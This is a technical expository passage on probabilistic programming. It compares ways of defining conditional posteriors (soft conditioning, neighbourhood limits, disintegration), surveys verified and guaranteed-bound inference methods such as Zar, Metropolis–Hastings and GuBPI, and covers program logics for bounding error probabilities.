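  let _ = (if measured then observe 2.0 from normal(h, 0.1)
           else return()) in
  return(h))
```

The program's answer depends on the unit of length because it adds the weights of runs with a measurement, which have a unit, to the weights of runs without one, which have none. Averaged over heights, the density of a reading of 2.0 metres is 0.66 per metre. Runs with a measurement therefore have average weight 0.66, runs without one have weight 1, and the posterior mean is 1.81 metres. In centimetres the density is 0.0066, so runs with a measurement contribute very little and the mean is 170.2 centimetres. Jacobs ran both versions in Anglican and got about 1.81 and about 170.

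Soft conditioning can give the wrong answer even when the observed event has positive probability and Bayes' rule applies. In an example from Staton, American grades run up to 4 and Indian grades up to 10. In each country, the top 1% of students get exactly the maximum and the rest are spread uniformly below it. A student who is initially equally likely to be American or Indian turns out to have a grade of exactly 4. Only Americans have a positive probability of that grade, so the student is American with probability 1. Soft conditioning adds the probability of a perfect American grade to the density of ordinary American grades, weighs the sum against the density of ordinary Indian grades, and gives 72%.

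### Neighbourhood limits

Jacobs defines the conditional probability as a limit,

P(A | E) = lim P(A and E_ε) / P(E_ε) as ε → 0,

where each E_ε has positive probability and the events shrink to E. The programmer chooses them by giving every observation a width, such as "1 metre times ε".

To compute the limit, Jacobs replaces ordinary weights with numbers of the form rεⁿ. Multiplying two such numbers multiplies the r's and adds the exponents. Adding two keeps only the one with the lower exponent, because ε² is negligible next to ε. Jacobs proves that the weighted averages computed this way equal the limit, provided ε appears only in the widths and the arithmetic never divides by exact zero. There is an implementation in the programming language Julia.

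In the height program, measured runs now have weights proportional to ε and the others have weight 1, so only unmeasured runs count and the measurement has no effect. The posterior mean is 1.70 metres, or 170 centimetres. The event "no measurement, or a reading of exactly 2.0" has probability one half, so Bayes' rule applies to it and gives the same answer. The result for the grade example is also correct.

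The method's strongest example is a change of scale. Suppose x and y are sound levels drawn from normal distributions with means 10 and 15 and standard deviation 5, and the program conditions on x = y. Soft conditioning gives x a posterior mean of 12.5. If the program instead conditions on eˣ = eʸ, an equivalent condition, soft conditioning gives a mean of 0. Jacobs's language gives 12.5 in both cases if the width changes from ε to eˣε along with the scale.

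The language allows only strictly increasing changes of scale, which excludes squaring, so it cannot express X² = 4 directly, but the limit is easy to work out by hand. X² lies within ε of 4 when X lies in one of two short intervals, around 2 and −2, which have equal probability. In the limit, any small interval around 2 has probability one half, as it should.

Saad objects that these limits do not form a probability distribution. The set containing just 2 and −2 has probability zero under the normal distribution, so its conditional probability is 0 for every ε and in the limit. But a distribution that gives probability one half to every small interval around 2, and the same around −2, must give that set probability 1. Saad proves that the same contradiction arises whenever an event of probability zero is approached through shrinking events that contain it. The usual fix requires only that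 the averages of bounded continuous functions converge. Here that gives probability one half to each point, so the objection seems less serious than it first sounds.

Another of Jacobs's programs is a harder case for neighbourhood limits. It tosses a coin to decide whether to measure a person's height, which reads 2.0 metres, or their weight, which reads 90 kilograms. Height has a normal prior with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5 metres, and weight has a normal prior with mean 70 kilograms and standard deviation 30 kilograms. The measurement errors have standard deviations of 0.1 metres and 5 kilograms. If the neighbourhoods have widths of ε metres and ε kilograms, the limiting posterior probability that the program measured height is 98%. If the widths are ε centimetres and ε kilograms, it is 38%. Jacobs regards the widths as essential to the question, and they are well motivated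 if they reflect the precision of the instruments. Saad regards them as arbitrary constants from outside the model.

Saad's deeper criticism concerns the event itself. Someone who had taken a reading would normally know which instrument it came from, so an experiment that taught them only that "height was measured as 2.0, or weight was measured as 90" is hard to imagine. Saad also proves that no single random quantity Z can produce all such events as the two readings vary. The events "Z = z" for different values z never overlap, but the readings (2.0, 90) and (1.0, 90) give different events that do overlap, since both include the runs that measured a weight of 90.

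### Disintegration

Disintegration starts from a fixed function t that maps each complete run x to the value a person would observe, z = t(x). Let μ be the distribution of runs and ν the resulting distribution of observed values. A disintegration is a Markov kernel that assigns each z a distribution μ(· | z) over runs, such that

- μ(· | z) gives probability 1 to the runs with t(x) = z, for all z outside a set of ν-probability zero, and
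- μ(A) = ∫ μ(A | z) ν(dz) for every measurable set of runs A.

The equation means that drawing an observation from ν, and then a run from the conditional distribution given that observation, produces runs with exactly the same distribution as the program's own.

For the test, t(x) = x², and the kernel assigns probability 1/2 to each of √z and −√z, so at z = 4 it assigns 1/2 to each of 2 and −2. Drawing z from the distribution of X² and then choosing a sign at random reproduces the standard normal distribution, so the equation holds.

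A disintegration exists for nearly all the spaces used in applied statistics, and any two disintegrations for the same t agree except on a set of observations of probability zero. This avoids the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox because latitude and longitude are different functions t and can give different answers. But the definition does not determine the posterior at any single value of a continuous observation. The equation would still hold if the posterior at z = 4 were replaced with anything else. A continuous formula, like the one with the coin, is the natural choice, but the definition does not require it.

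The height program has no disintegration until we specify t. The program could return t as a list that contains the reading if there was a measurement and is empty otherwise. Observing [2.0] then means that the coin led to a measurement, and the posterior mean is 1.99 metres. Observing an empty list gives a mean of 1.70 metres.

| Example | Soft conditioning | Neighbourhood limits | Disintegration |
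|---|---|---|---|
| X² = 4 | Total weight 0, no posterior | One half each by hand, but not expressible in Jacobs's language | One half each |
| Height measured in one branch | 1.81 m or 170.2 cm | 1.70 m | 1.99 m with a reading, 1.70 m without |
| Grade of exactly 4 | 72% American | 100% American | 100% American |

### Saad's theorem

Knowing that a disintegration exists does not tell an inference algorithm how to weight a run. Saad derives a formula for the weights. In Saad's language a program has no observations in the middle. It returns a list of real numbers at the end, and a single instruction fixes the observed value z of that list. For a run x with t(x) = z, the posterior density is

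p(x | z) = p(x) r(z) / (p(z) J(x)).

Here p(x) is the prior density of the run and p(z) is the normalising constant. The Jacobian J(x) measures how much t stretches small distances near x. For squaring, J(x) = |2x|, which is 4 at both 2 and −2, so each point has the unnormalised weight 0.054/4 = 0.0135. The weights sum to 0.027, so each point has probability one half. The textbook calculation gave 2 instead of one half because it left out the division by 4. In less symmetric examples, the Jacobian also changes the relative weights of the points, because a small range of observed values corresponds to a shorter range of x where t is steeper.

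The factor r(z) is 1 or 0, depending on the rank of the path the program takes through its branches and loops. A path's rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which its output can vary continuously. A path of rank m gives a region of width ε around z a probability of order εᵐ, so among the paths that can produce z, only those with the lowest rank keep any posterior probability. The path that produces a perfect American grade has rank 0 and those that produce ordinary grades have rank 1, so the student must be American.

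The theorem covers programs that halt with probability 1, including those with loops and infinitely many possible paths. Each basic draw must come from a discrete distribution or one with an ordinary density. On each path, with the discrete draws held fixed, t must be continuously differentiable and have constant rank. Squaring has rank 0 at x = 0 and rank 1 elsewhere, so a program that can return exactly 0 with positive probability needs a separate branch for that value. Under these conditions, Saad proves that the formula defines a disintegration, and hence a correct posterior for almost every observation drawn from the model.

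This mathematics has not been implemented or checked by machine, and Saad knows of no language that supports the construction in full generality. One obstacle is that an algorithm has to generate runs that satisfy t(x) = z exactly. This is easy if z is a list of some of the program's draws, but there is no default method when the solutions form a complicated curve or surface. Another obstacle is that the ranks depend on the whole program.

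Hakaru computes disintegrations by symbolic algebra and accepts conditions such as x + y − 8 = 0 directly, but Jacobs notes that it allows only one such observation, at the end of the program. Vákár and Ong's disintegration theorem for s-finite kernels supports this kind of exact inference. Saad requires the measures on observed values to be σ-finite, a narrower class than s-finite, because the explicit formula relies on ordinary densities.

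### Programs without a posterior

A zero total can mean that the data are impossible, as with −42 buses. Under soft conditioning, it can also mean that the program expresses a sensible question in a form the method cannot handle, as with X² = 4, and the total alone does not show which is the case.

Even a simple model can have an infinite total. One of Saad's programs draws a variance v from a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is itself uniform between 0 and 1, then observes 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The normal density at 0 is 1/√(2πv), which grows without limit as v approaches 0. When the shape parameter is at most one half, the gamma distribution gives small variances so much probability that the average weight is infinite, which makes the total infinite. The total is finite for any observation other than 0.

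As in the astronomer's case, such observations have probability zero under the model, but they can still occur in recorded data because instruments round. An instrument that rounds to two decimal places will sometimes show 0.00, and a program that treats this reading as exact then has no posterior. Conditioning on the interval from −0.005 to 0.005 would be better, because the interval has positive probability and Bayes' rule applies. Jacobs's language allows intervals of ordinary width as well as infinitesimal ones, although those of ordinary width usually take more computation than densities.

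Nor does a theorem about almost every observation establish that the posterior exists for one particular dataset, which any bound on that posterior requires.

### The case for soft conditioning

Despite these failures, the major languages still use soft conditioning, partly because it is compositional, meaning that the effect of an observation depends only on a density at that point in the program. Saad's ranks lack this property, since a new branch that can produce the same data at a lower rank removes all the posterior probability from the existing branches. Soft conditioning also needs only one density calculation per observation.

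Weighting runs by density is correct on the models that most users write. A regression, a mixture model or a time series usually has a fixed dataset, and every run scores the same data points. Staton shows that the weighted average is then a conditional distribution given the data, if all the densities refer to the same base measure, such as length on the real line. Jacobs's method gives the same answers on these programs because the additional widths cancel. Jacobs does not think the paradoxes rule out practical use, since users can avoid the programs that cause them. Some languages prevent many of these paradoxes by design. Stan, for example, does not allow random branching.

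Some uses of score do not involve conditioning. Staton mentions programs that weight runs by how closely a generated image resembles a target. Users of these programs want only the unnormalised measure.

A theorem about a softly conditioned program is a theorem about a weighted measure. To read it as a statement about the posterior given the data, one must also show that every path observes the same quantities and that the densities share a base measure. These conditions are usually obvious from the code if the program has no branches, but they need a proof if the program chooses at random what to observe.

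## Whether an inference algorithm computes the posterior

Defining a posterior is a separate task from computing it. The computation generally requires an integral over every possible run of the program. Ścibior (2018), in *Formally justified and modular Bayesian inference for probabilistic programs*, notes that the problem is #P-hard for discrete programs, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and undecidable for continuous ones. Most systems therefore approximate, and a claim that their inference is "correct" can mean three different things. They are easy to compare on a program whose posterior is known:

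```
normalize(
  let x = sample(uniform(0, 1)) in
  let _ = score(x) in
  return(x))
```

The prior density is 1 and the score multiplies it by x. The product integrates to 1/2, so the posterior density is 2x. The posterior probability that x is at most 1/2 is 1/4.

- **Exact:** the algorithm's output has the posterior as its distribution. Here one can draw two uniform numbers and return the larger. Both are at most t with probability t², which corresponds to the density 2t.
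- **Convergent:** the output approaches the posterior as the algorithm does more work, with no promise about how close it is at any given time.
- **Bounded:** the algorithm stops after finite work and returns a range that certainly contains the true value, such as 0.125 to 0.375 for the probability of 1/4.

### Verified densities and samplers

A density determines a distribution, so one way to get an exact result is to compute the density of a program's output symbolically. Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow (2017), in *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions*, built a compiler that does this. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the compiler returns a function f for a well-typed program without free variables, then f is measurable and non-negative, and integrating f over a set gives exactly the probability that the semantics assigns to that set.

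The compiler works by rules that match the constructs of the language, with several rules for some constructs. Suppose a program draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p. The rule for a draw with a random parameter multiplies the density of the parameter by the probability of the result and integrates over the parameter, which gives

P(heads) = ∫₀¹ 1 × p dp.

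The compiler outputs this integral as an expression. Someone still has to work out that it equals 1/2, and for a larger program the integral may have no closed form.

The language has five built-in distributions (Bernoulli, Poisson, normal and two uniform ones) and no recursion or lists. It also has no score, but its Fail instruction gives a run zero mass. A program that fails whenever the data do not match therefore denotes an unnormalised posterior, and the compiler never divides by the total mass. The theorem also allows the compiler to return nothing, as it must for a program that returns the real number 2, because a distribution concentrated on a single real number has no density. The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors in an actual computation.

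Many users want samples instead of a formula. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022), in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*, describe Zar, a compiler verified in Rocq that turns discrete programs into samplers whose only source of randomness is fair coin flips. One example tosses a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads until it lands tails, counts the heads, and conditions on the count being prime. The count has no upper limit, but the posterior is easy to approximate by hand. The count is 2 with probability about 0.47 and 3 with probability about 0.31.

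Zar first has to replace the biased coin with fair flips. Two fair flips have four equally likely outcomes, so a sampler can count two of them as heads and one as tails, and repeat both flips on the fourth. The sampler also restarts whenever a run violates the observation. In the example, about 32% of runs end in a prime, so a sample takes about three attempts on average.

Bagnall and colleagues prove that if the incoming bits are uniformly distributed, the share of samples with any given property converges to the posterior probability of that property as the number of samples grows. Each sample has the posterior distribution, even if the user draws only a few.

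They also ran the compiled samplers on several examples, including a simulated race between a hare and a tortoise, and found that some used close to the minimum possible number of random bits. But they proved nothing about the samplers' running time, memory use or number of random bits. The lack of a bound on running time matters for conditioning, since an observation with probability one in a million takes a million attempts on average. Zar accepts only rational probabilities and programs that halt with probability 1. Its correctness guarantee depends on several axioms and on the correct translation of the verified code into OCaml and Python.

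Exactness matters even for simulating a die roll, where programmers make mistakes. A common shortcut takes a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and keeps its remainder on division by 6. Four of the remainders then have probability 43/256 and the other two have probability 42/256. These differ from 1/6 by at most 0.26 percentage points, while the frequency of a face over 10,000 rolls has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so a test of that size would probably miss the bias. Bagnall and colleagues provide a verified Python package for uniform sampling.

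Zilken, Batz and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, prove by hand that a more efficient method, the Fast Dice Roller, is exact for every number of sides. For a six-sided die, it combines three fair bits into a number from 0 to 7 and returns the number if it is below 6. If the number is 6 or 7, it keeps which of the two occurred as one fair bit and continues from there. The proof shows that a property of the whole distribution holds throughout the loop, namely that the current number is uniform over the current range. A model checker, which examines a program's states exhaustively, could confirm the result only for finitely many numbers of sides. They also verify a sampler for arbitrary distributions on finitely many values.

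### Likelihood weighting

Zar's restarts become hopeless when the data are unlikely, and they cannot handle continuous observations at all. Likelihood weighting keeps every run and uses its weight. After N runs with results x₁, …, x_N and weights w₁, …, w_N, it estimates the posterior probability of a set A as

(sum of the weights of runs with xᵢ in A) / (sum of all the weights).

When the numerator and denominator are each divided by N, the numerator converges to the unnormalised measure of A and the denominator to the total measure, by the law of large numbers. Their ratio therefore converges to the posterior probability of A, provided that the total measure is positive and finite.

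For the program with score(x), the estimate of the 1/4 has a standard deviation of about 0.41/√N, or 1.3 percentage points after 1,000 runs. For other models, the estimate can be far off after many more runs, even though it converges to the posterior in the limit. Suppose that a machine has a fault with probability one in a million, and that an alarm always sounds if there is a fault and sounds with probability one in a billion otherwise. After an alarm, the posterior probability of a fault is 99.9%. But there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 runs contains a fault, and the estimate is then exactly 0. All the weights are then equal, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

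The convergence theorem is true of this model. It just takes millions of runs before the estimate starts to resemble the answer.

### The Metropolis–Hastings step

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods move through the possible runs instead of drawing each one afresh. The next state depends only on the current one, and the aim is for the states to be distributed like the posterior in the long run. Most of these methods build on the Metropolis–Hastings step. Let π be the target density and let q(y | x) be the density with which the algorithm proposes moving from x to y. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

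α(x, y) = min(1, π(y) q(x | y) / (π(x) q(y | x)))

and otherwise stays at x. Only a ratio of target densities appears, so the normalising constant cancels. As *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) points out, this and the free choice of proposal make the method very flexible, but the steps have to run one after another and do not parallelise naturally.

To see why the step is correct, multiply the target density at x by the density of an accepted move to y:

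π(x) q(y | x) α(x, y) = min(π(x) q(y | x), π(y) q(x | y)).

The right-hand side does not change if x and y trade places. In the long run, accepted moves from x to y are therefore exactly as frequent as moves from y to x, a property called detailed balance. Rejected moves go nowhere and balance trivially. If the current state already has the distribution π, then every region loses as much probability as it gains, and the next state has the distribution π too. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives this derivation for general states and proposals. (*Approximations in Probabilistic Programs* (2019) describes detailed balance as necessary as well as sufficient for π to stay unchanged. It is only sufficient: a walk that always steps clockwise round a triangle preserves the uniform distribution without balancing.)

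In the example, π(x) = 2x. If the algorithm proposes a fresh uniform number each time, the proposal density q is 1, the acceptance probability is min(1, y/x), and both sides of the balance equation equal 2 min(x, y). The algorithm accepts a proposed move from 0.8 to 0.4 half the time and always accepts the reverse move.

Preserving the posterior does not guarantee converging to it. For example, an algorithm that never moves preserves every distribution. To converge, the chain must also be able to reach every region with positive posterior probability, which is called irreducibility, and it must not cycle. If there are two equally likely states and the algorithm always proposes switching to the other, it accepts every proposal and alternates forever.

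Under these conditions, standard theorems guarantee convergence from almost every starting point, but they don't give a rate. Suppose a posterior has two separate peaks of equal size and the chain crosses between them with probability one in a million per step. After 10,000 steps, there is a 99% chance that the chain has visited only one peak.

### Correctness for whole languages

The textbook derivation assumes that the states and densities are given. In a probabilistic program, different runs can make different numbers of random draws, so someone has to define the space of runs, show that everything on it is measurable, and connect it to the program's meaning. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Borgström, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2017) does this for a language modelled on Church, with recursion and functions as values.

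"A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming" treats a program as a deterministic function of its trace, the list of random numbers drawn during a run. Each trace determines a result and a weight. Integrating the weights over all traces that lead to a given set of results recovers the program's meaning. The paper gives a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm that moves between traces, and proves that the distribution of its results converges to the program's meaning, conditional on the program terminating without an error. The proof shows that the algorithm's Markov chain is irreducible and aperiodic, then applies a classical convergence theorem.

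Their language allows only scores above 0 and up to 1, which excludes some likelihoods as written, such as the bus-gap density of 1.42. If the density has an upper limit and every run makes the same number of scores, dividing each score by a large enough constant brings them all into range without changing the posterior. If the number of scores varies between runs, the division changes the runs' relative weights and can change the posterior.

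Ścibior's proofs allow unbounded likelihoods and use quasi-Borel spaces to handle functions as values. They cover MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo, which runs many simulations in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. A transformation is correct if it preserves the measure that the program denotes. Correct transformations can be combined freely, so Ścibior could build elaborate algorithms from small parts in a Haskell library whose types rule out invalid combinations. Convergence needs a separate argument, because a transformation that does nothing also preserves the measure. The library follows the mathematics closely, but the proofs do not cover the Haskell code.

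Correct samplers can give wrong results when combined. Suppose a program tosses one fair coin, and a strategy redraws the coin only when it shows heads. Each redraw is exact, but once the coin lands tails, it stays tails. In *Compositional Inference Metaprogramming with Convergence Guarantees*, Handa, Mansinghka and Rinard (2019) identify two conditions that exclude such cases when different algorithms work on different parts of a trace. It must be possible to undo any sequence of changes under the same selection strategy, and the strategies together must connect the whole space of traces. They prove that the combination converges if these conditions hold and each part has a suitable convergent algorithm.

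Cornish and Wang (2026), in *A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, derive the conditions for detailed balance from rules for composing and adding kernels, without working directly with integrals. Their version of the step acts on a state ξ and has a fixed map φ that undoes itself when applied twice. The step moves to φ(ξ) with probability α(ξ) and otherwise stays put. In ordinary Metropolis–Hastings, ξ is the pair of the current and the proposed value, and φ swaps them. Detailed balance then requires

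α(ξ) = α(φ(ξ)) r(ξ),

where r(ξ) is the density of the swapped pair divided by the density of the original. Where a swap would lead to a pair that the algorithm could never produce, α must be 0. A proposal that only ever increases x, for example, must always be rejected. An earlier theorem had shown that such conditions are sufficient, and Cornish and Wang show that they are also necessary. The result concerns balance, so it does not imply convergence.

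### Machine-checked rates of convergence

The proofs about languages in the previous section are all on paper, and none of them bounds the error after a given number of steps. For the small example, such a bound is easy to derive by hand. Since x is at most 1, the acceptance probability min(1, y/x) is at least y, which is half the posterior density 2y. Each step can therefore be viewed as an exact draw from the posterior with probability at least 1/2, wherever the chain is. After an exact draw the distribution stays correct, so after n steps no event's probability is off by more than 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a million for n = 20.

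This argument works because one inequality covers every starting point. For realistic targets, such inequalities are much harder to prove. *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (September 2026) gives one for an algorithm that uses the slope of the target density to choose its proposals and has a random step size. The accompanying Lean development formalises all the stated results except four lemmas, which it avoids by proving the conclusions another way.

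The spectral gap is a number γ that measures how fast the influence of a chain's starting point fades. If the chain stays put with probability 1/2 at each step, which prevents cycling, each step multiplies an averaged measure of the remaining discrepancy by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.001, about 13,800 steps reduce the discrepancy by a factor of a million. Making a chain stay put in this way halves its gap.

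A rate like this turns a limit theorem into a bound on a finite run only if the user can also bound the initial discrepancy and show that the posterior meets the theorem's assumptions. The Lean proof covers the algorithm as a mathematical object. It does not verify an implementation or connect one to a programming language.

### Bounds from intervals

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, avoid the question of convergence by computing ranges instead of samples. They run the program on a list of intervals, each standing for all the values that one random draw could take there. Interval arithmetic then gives a range for the result and a range for the weight. Here are the calculations for the program with score(x), with the interval from 0 to 1 cut into four:

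| Interval for x | Length | Range of the weight | Range of length × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.125 to 0.1875 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

The shared endpoints have probability zero and can be ignored. Adding the rows gives the mass with x at most 1/2 a range of 0.0625 to 0.1875, and the mass with x above 1/2 a range of 0.3125 to 0.4375. The posterior probability of "at most 1/2" is smallest if the first mass is as small as possible and the second as large as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

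0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.4375) = 0.125, and 0.1875 / (0.1875 + 0.3125) = 0.375.

The true value, 0.25, is midway between the bounds. Dividing by the range of the total, 0.375 to 0.625, gives the weaker bounds 0.1 and 0.5 because it combines masses that cannot occur together. With an even number n of equal intervals, the tighter bounds are 1/4 − 1/(2n) and 1/4 + 1/(2n), so 100 intervals give 0.245 and 0.255.

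The calculation also proves that the posterior exists, since the total lies between two positive, finite numbers.

In general, the lower bound adds up boxes of draws whose results certainly lie in the set of interest, using the smallest possible weights, and is valid if the boxes do not overlap. The upper bound adds up the boxes whose results might lie in the set, using the largest possible weights, and is valid if the boxes cover almost all runs. Beutner and colleagues prove on paper that these conditions suffice.

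They also prove that finer boxes can bring the bounds as close together as desired, for programs that halt with probability 1 and meet some further conditions. One of these is that a draw may appear at most once in each branch condition, each score and the returned value, because interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of an expression that repeats a draw. For example, if s lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives s − s the range −1 to 1, although it is always 0. Smaller intervals narrow this range but never reduce it to exactly 0. A weight with no upper limit can also make the upper bound infinite if there are only finitely many boxes.

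### What the intervals caught

The tool GuBPI is most impressive on a program about a lost pedestrian. The pedestrian starts at an unknown distance of up to 3 km from home and repeatedly walks up to 1 km in a random direction along a road until reaching home. A step counter then reports a total of 1.1 km, with a standard deviation of 0.1 km. The problem is to infer the starting distance from this reading.

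Anglican, using likelihood weighting, and Pyro, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (an MCMC method that uses gradients), gave visibly different answers. GuBPI's bounds excluded Pyro's answer and were consistent with Anglican's. Computing the bounds took 84 minutes, while Pyro took about an hour to produce its 10,000 samples.

The program has no limit on the number of steps, so GuBPI stops following each run at a chosen depth and bounds everything that could happen afterwards. Long continuations cannot contribute much here, because a pedestrian who has already walked 2.1 km must end with a total distance at least ten standard deviations above the reading, where the density is below 10⁻²¹.

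Simulation-based calibration, a statistical check, was less successful. It draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them, runs the inference algorithm on the data and tests whether the true parameters rank uniformly among the posterior samples. On the pedestrian program it ran for 32 hours without a clear result, and Beutner and colleagues estimated that a conclusive test would take over 300 hours.

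GuBPI can also handle loops that exact solvers cut short. For one program, the result from PSI, a symbolic solver, has a spike at 10 because PSI's version of the program stops the loop there. GuBPI computes bounds for the version with no loop limit.

The guarantee covers GuBPI's mathematics, but the tool itself is an unverified prototype written in F#. In one comparison, an earlier tool that also computed guaranteed bounds put a probability between 0.55 and 0.56, while GuBPI put it between 0.0003 and 0.0004, so at least one of them was wrong. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI, which is good evidence about that query but doesn't prove that the code is correct.

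### Cost and later methods

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of random draws. With 100 intervals for each of ten draws, there are 10²⁰ boxes. When scores and branch conditions are linear, GuBPI can do better by splitting the range of a whole linear expression instead of the range of each draw, but this only postpones the exponential growth. GuBPI took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional model with two peaks and 4 hours on the two-dimensional version. Calibration took 1 hour and 1.5 hours, respectively, to diagnose the wrong samples from Pyro on these models, and it was clearly better in higher dimensions. The number of paths also grows rapidly in programs with many branches, and GuBPI follows each path.

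Beutner and colleagues recommend the method mainly for testing inference algorithms on small programs. That seems right, because a Bayesian neural network, which treats every weight as an unknown, would be far too large for a method that divides up the range of each draw.

The dependence on paths helps with rare events. In the alarm model, exploring both branches finds the fault immediately, however unlikely it is, and arithmetic then gives the posterior of 99.9%.

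Bounds on probabilities do not always give bounds on the mean. If a one-in-a-million share of the probability remains unexplored and the result has no upper limit, that share could contribute any amount to the mean. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) gives an automatic method for bounding the tail by a geometric sequence. If the probability of a result of at least n is at most Ccⁿ for every n, with c below 1, then the mean of a non-negative whole-number result is at most Cc/(1 − c). The method supports conditioning but does not allow continuous distributions.

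*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed bounds from a program's final result to its behaviour over time. The properties can describe infinite runs, for example that a system keeps returning to a safe state, and the observations can also be about what happens during a run. The prototype, TPInfer, computes upper and lower bounds on the posterior probability that such a property holds.

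## Bounding the error probability of a randomised program

For many randomised programs, the most important property of the output distribution is the probability of a wrong answer. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, uses randomly selected candidates to decide whether a number is prime, and occasionally labels a composite number "probably prime". A program logic, which is a set of rules for proving claims about a program one statement at a time, can bound the probability of an error without computing the whole distribution.

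In *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, Sato, Aguirre and colleagues (2019) apply such a logic to a program that estimates a mean by averaging n independent samples. They prove by induction on n that the average's expected value is the true mean and its variance is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one sample. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is then at most σ²/(nε²). For the program that estimates π from a billion random points, σ² is about 2.7, which gives the earlier figure of 0.27% for an error of 0.001 or more.

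### Working backwards from the result

The expected-value calculus for pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language, starts from the end of a program. The user picks a function f of the final state. If f is 1 in failed states and 0 in all others, its expected value is the probability of failure. The rules carry f backwards through the program until they reach the start. What they produce is the weakest pre-expectation, a function that gives the expected final value of f for each initial state. These are the main rules, as Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026) give them in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*:

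| Statement | Expected final value of f |
|---|---|
| x := t | f, with t in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | Apply the rule for C₂ to f, then the rule for C₁ to the result |
| {C₁} [p] {C₂} | p × (value for C₁) + (1 − p) × (value for C₂) |
| if (b) {C₁} else {C₂} | Value for C₁ where b holds, value for C₂ elsewhere |
| while (b) {C} | The least Y that equals f where b fails, and the value for C applied to Y where b holds |

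Suppose a program keeps trying to transfer a file. In each round, it has a 1% chance of corrupting the file and stopping. Otherwise, it is equally likely to finish or try again.

```
while (state = running) {
  { state := corrupt } [0.01] {
    { state := done } [0.5] { skip }
  }
}
```

Let f be 1 if the final state is "corrupt" and 0 otherwise, and let p be its expected value when the program is still running. The rules give

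p = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × p) = 0.01 + 0.495p,

so p is 0.0198.

Realistic loops rarely have such a simple solution, but an upper bound doesn't require one. It is enough to find a number q that satisfies 0.01 + 0.495q ≤ q. The probability of corruption within zero rounds is 0, which is at most q. If the probability within n rounds is at most q, then the probability within n + 1 rounds is at most 0.01 + 0.495q, which is also at most q. The bound therefore holds for any number of rounds, and also in the limit. For example, q = 0.02 works because 0.01 + 0.495 × 0.02 = 0.0199, while q = 0.019 fails because it is below the true probability.

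To prove a lower bound, we must do more than reverse the inequality. We also need a further argument, usually that the loop terminates. For example, a loop that does nothing forever gives the equation p = p, which every number satisfies, but the true probability of ending in any particular state is 0. The rule for loops therefore uses the least solution.

Computers can apply the rules automatically, but the answers can become very long. In one example from Basgöze and colleagues, a program goes through an array of N numbers and, at each positive entry, sets x to 0 with probability one half. If k entries are positive, the expected final value of x is its initial value divided by 2ᵏ. Existing tools write this as a list of 2ᴺ cases, one for each pattern of positive entries. Basgöze and colleagues use decision diagrams, which merge cases that lead to the same value, so the answer grows only with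 the square of N. With this method they could verify a network protocol with 25 participants, up from 5.

### Spending a budget for failure

Eris, a logic that Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Error Credits*, covers a richer language, with functions as values, unlimited recursion and memory that the program can change. It is a separation logic, in which a proof has to own whatever it uses, such as a location in memory. In Eris a proof also owns error credits, a budget for the probability of failure. Three rules govern the budget:

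- The proof may split its budget, save part of it for later or throw some away.
- At a random choice, the proof may give each outcome a different budget, as long as the average over outcomes equals the budget it had before.
- An outcome with a budget of 1 needs no further proof, because no probability exceeds 1.

If a proof that starts with budget ε shows that a program's result has some property, then the program returns a result without that property with probability at most ε. Aguirre and colleagues proved this theorem in Rocq.

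One of their examples is a sampler with a limited number of retries. For a six-sided die, it draws a number from 0 to 7, as the Fast Dice Roller does, but it rejects 6 and 7 and starts afresh. After n rejections it gives up. The proof puts nothing on the six accepted numbers, where no failure is possible, and four times the current budget on each of the two rejected ones. This keeps the average unchanged, since (6 × 0 + 2 × 4ε)/8 = ε. With three attempts allowed, a budget of 1/64 is enough:

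| Attempt | Budget before | Budget after accepting | Budget after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/64 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Second | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

After the third rejection, the budget is 1 and the proof is complete. The sampler therefore gives up with probability at most 1/64. With ten attempts, the bound is 1/4¹⁰, just under one in a million. In general, if the sampler draws from 0 to M, accepts 0 to N, and makes n attempts, the bound is ((M − N)/(M + 1))ⁿ.

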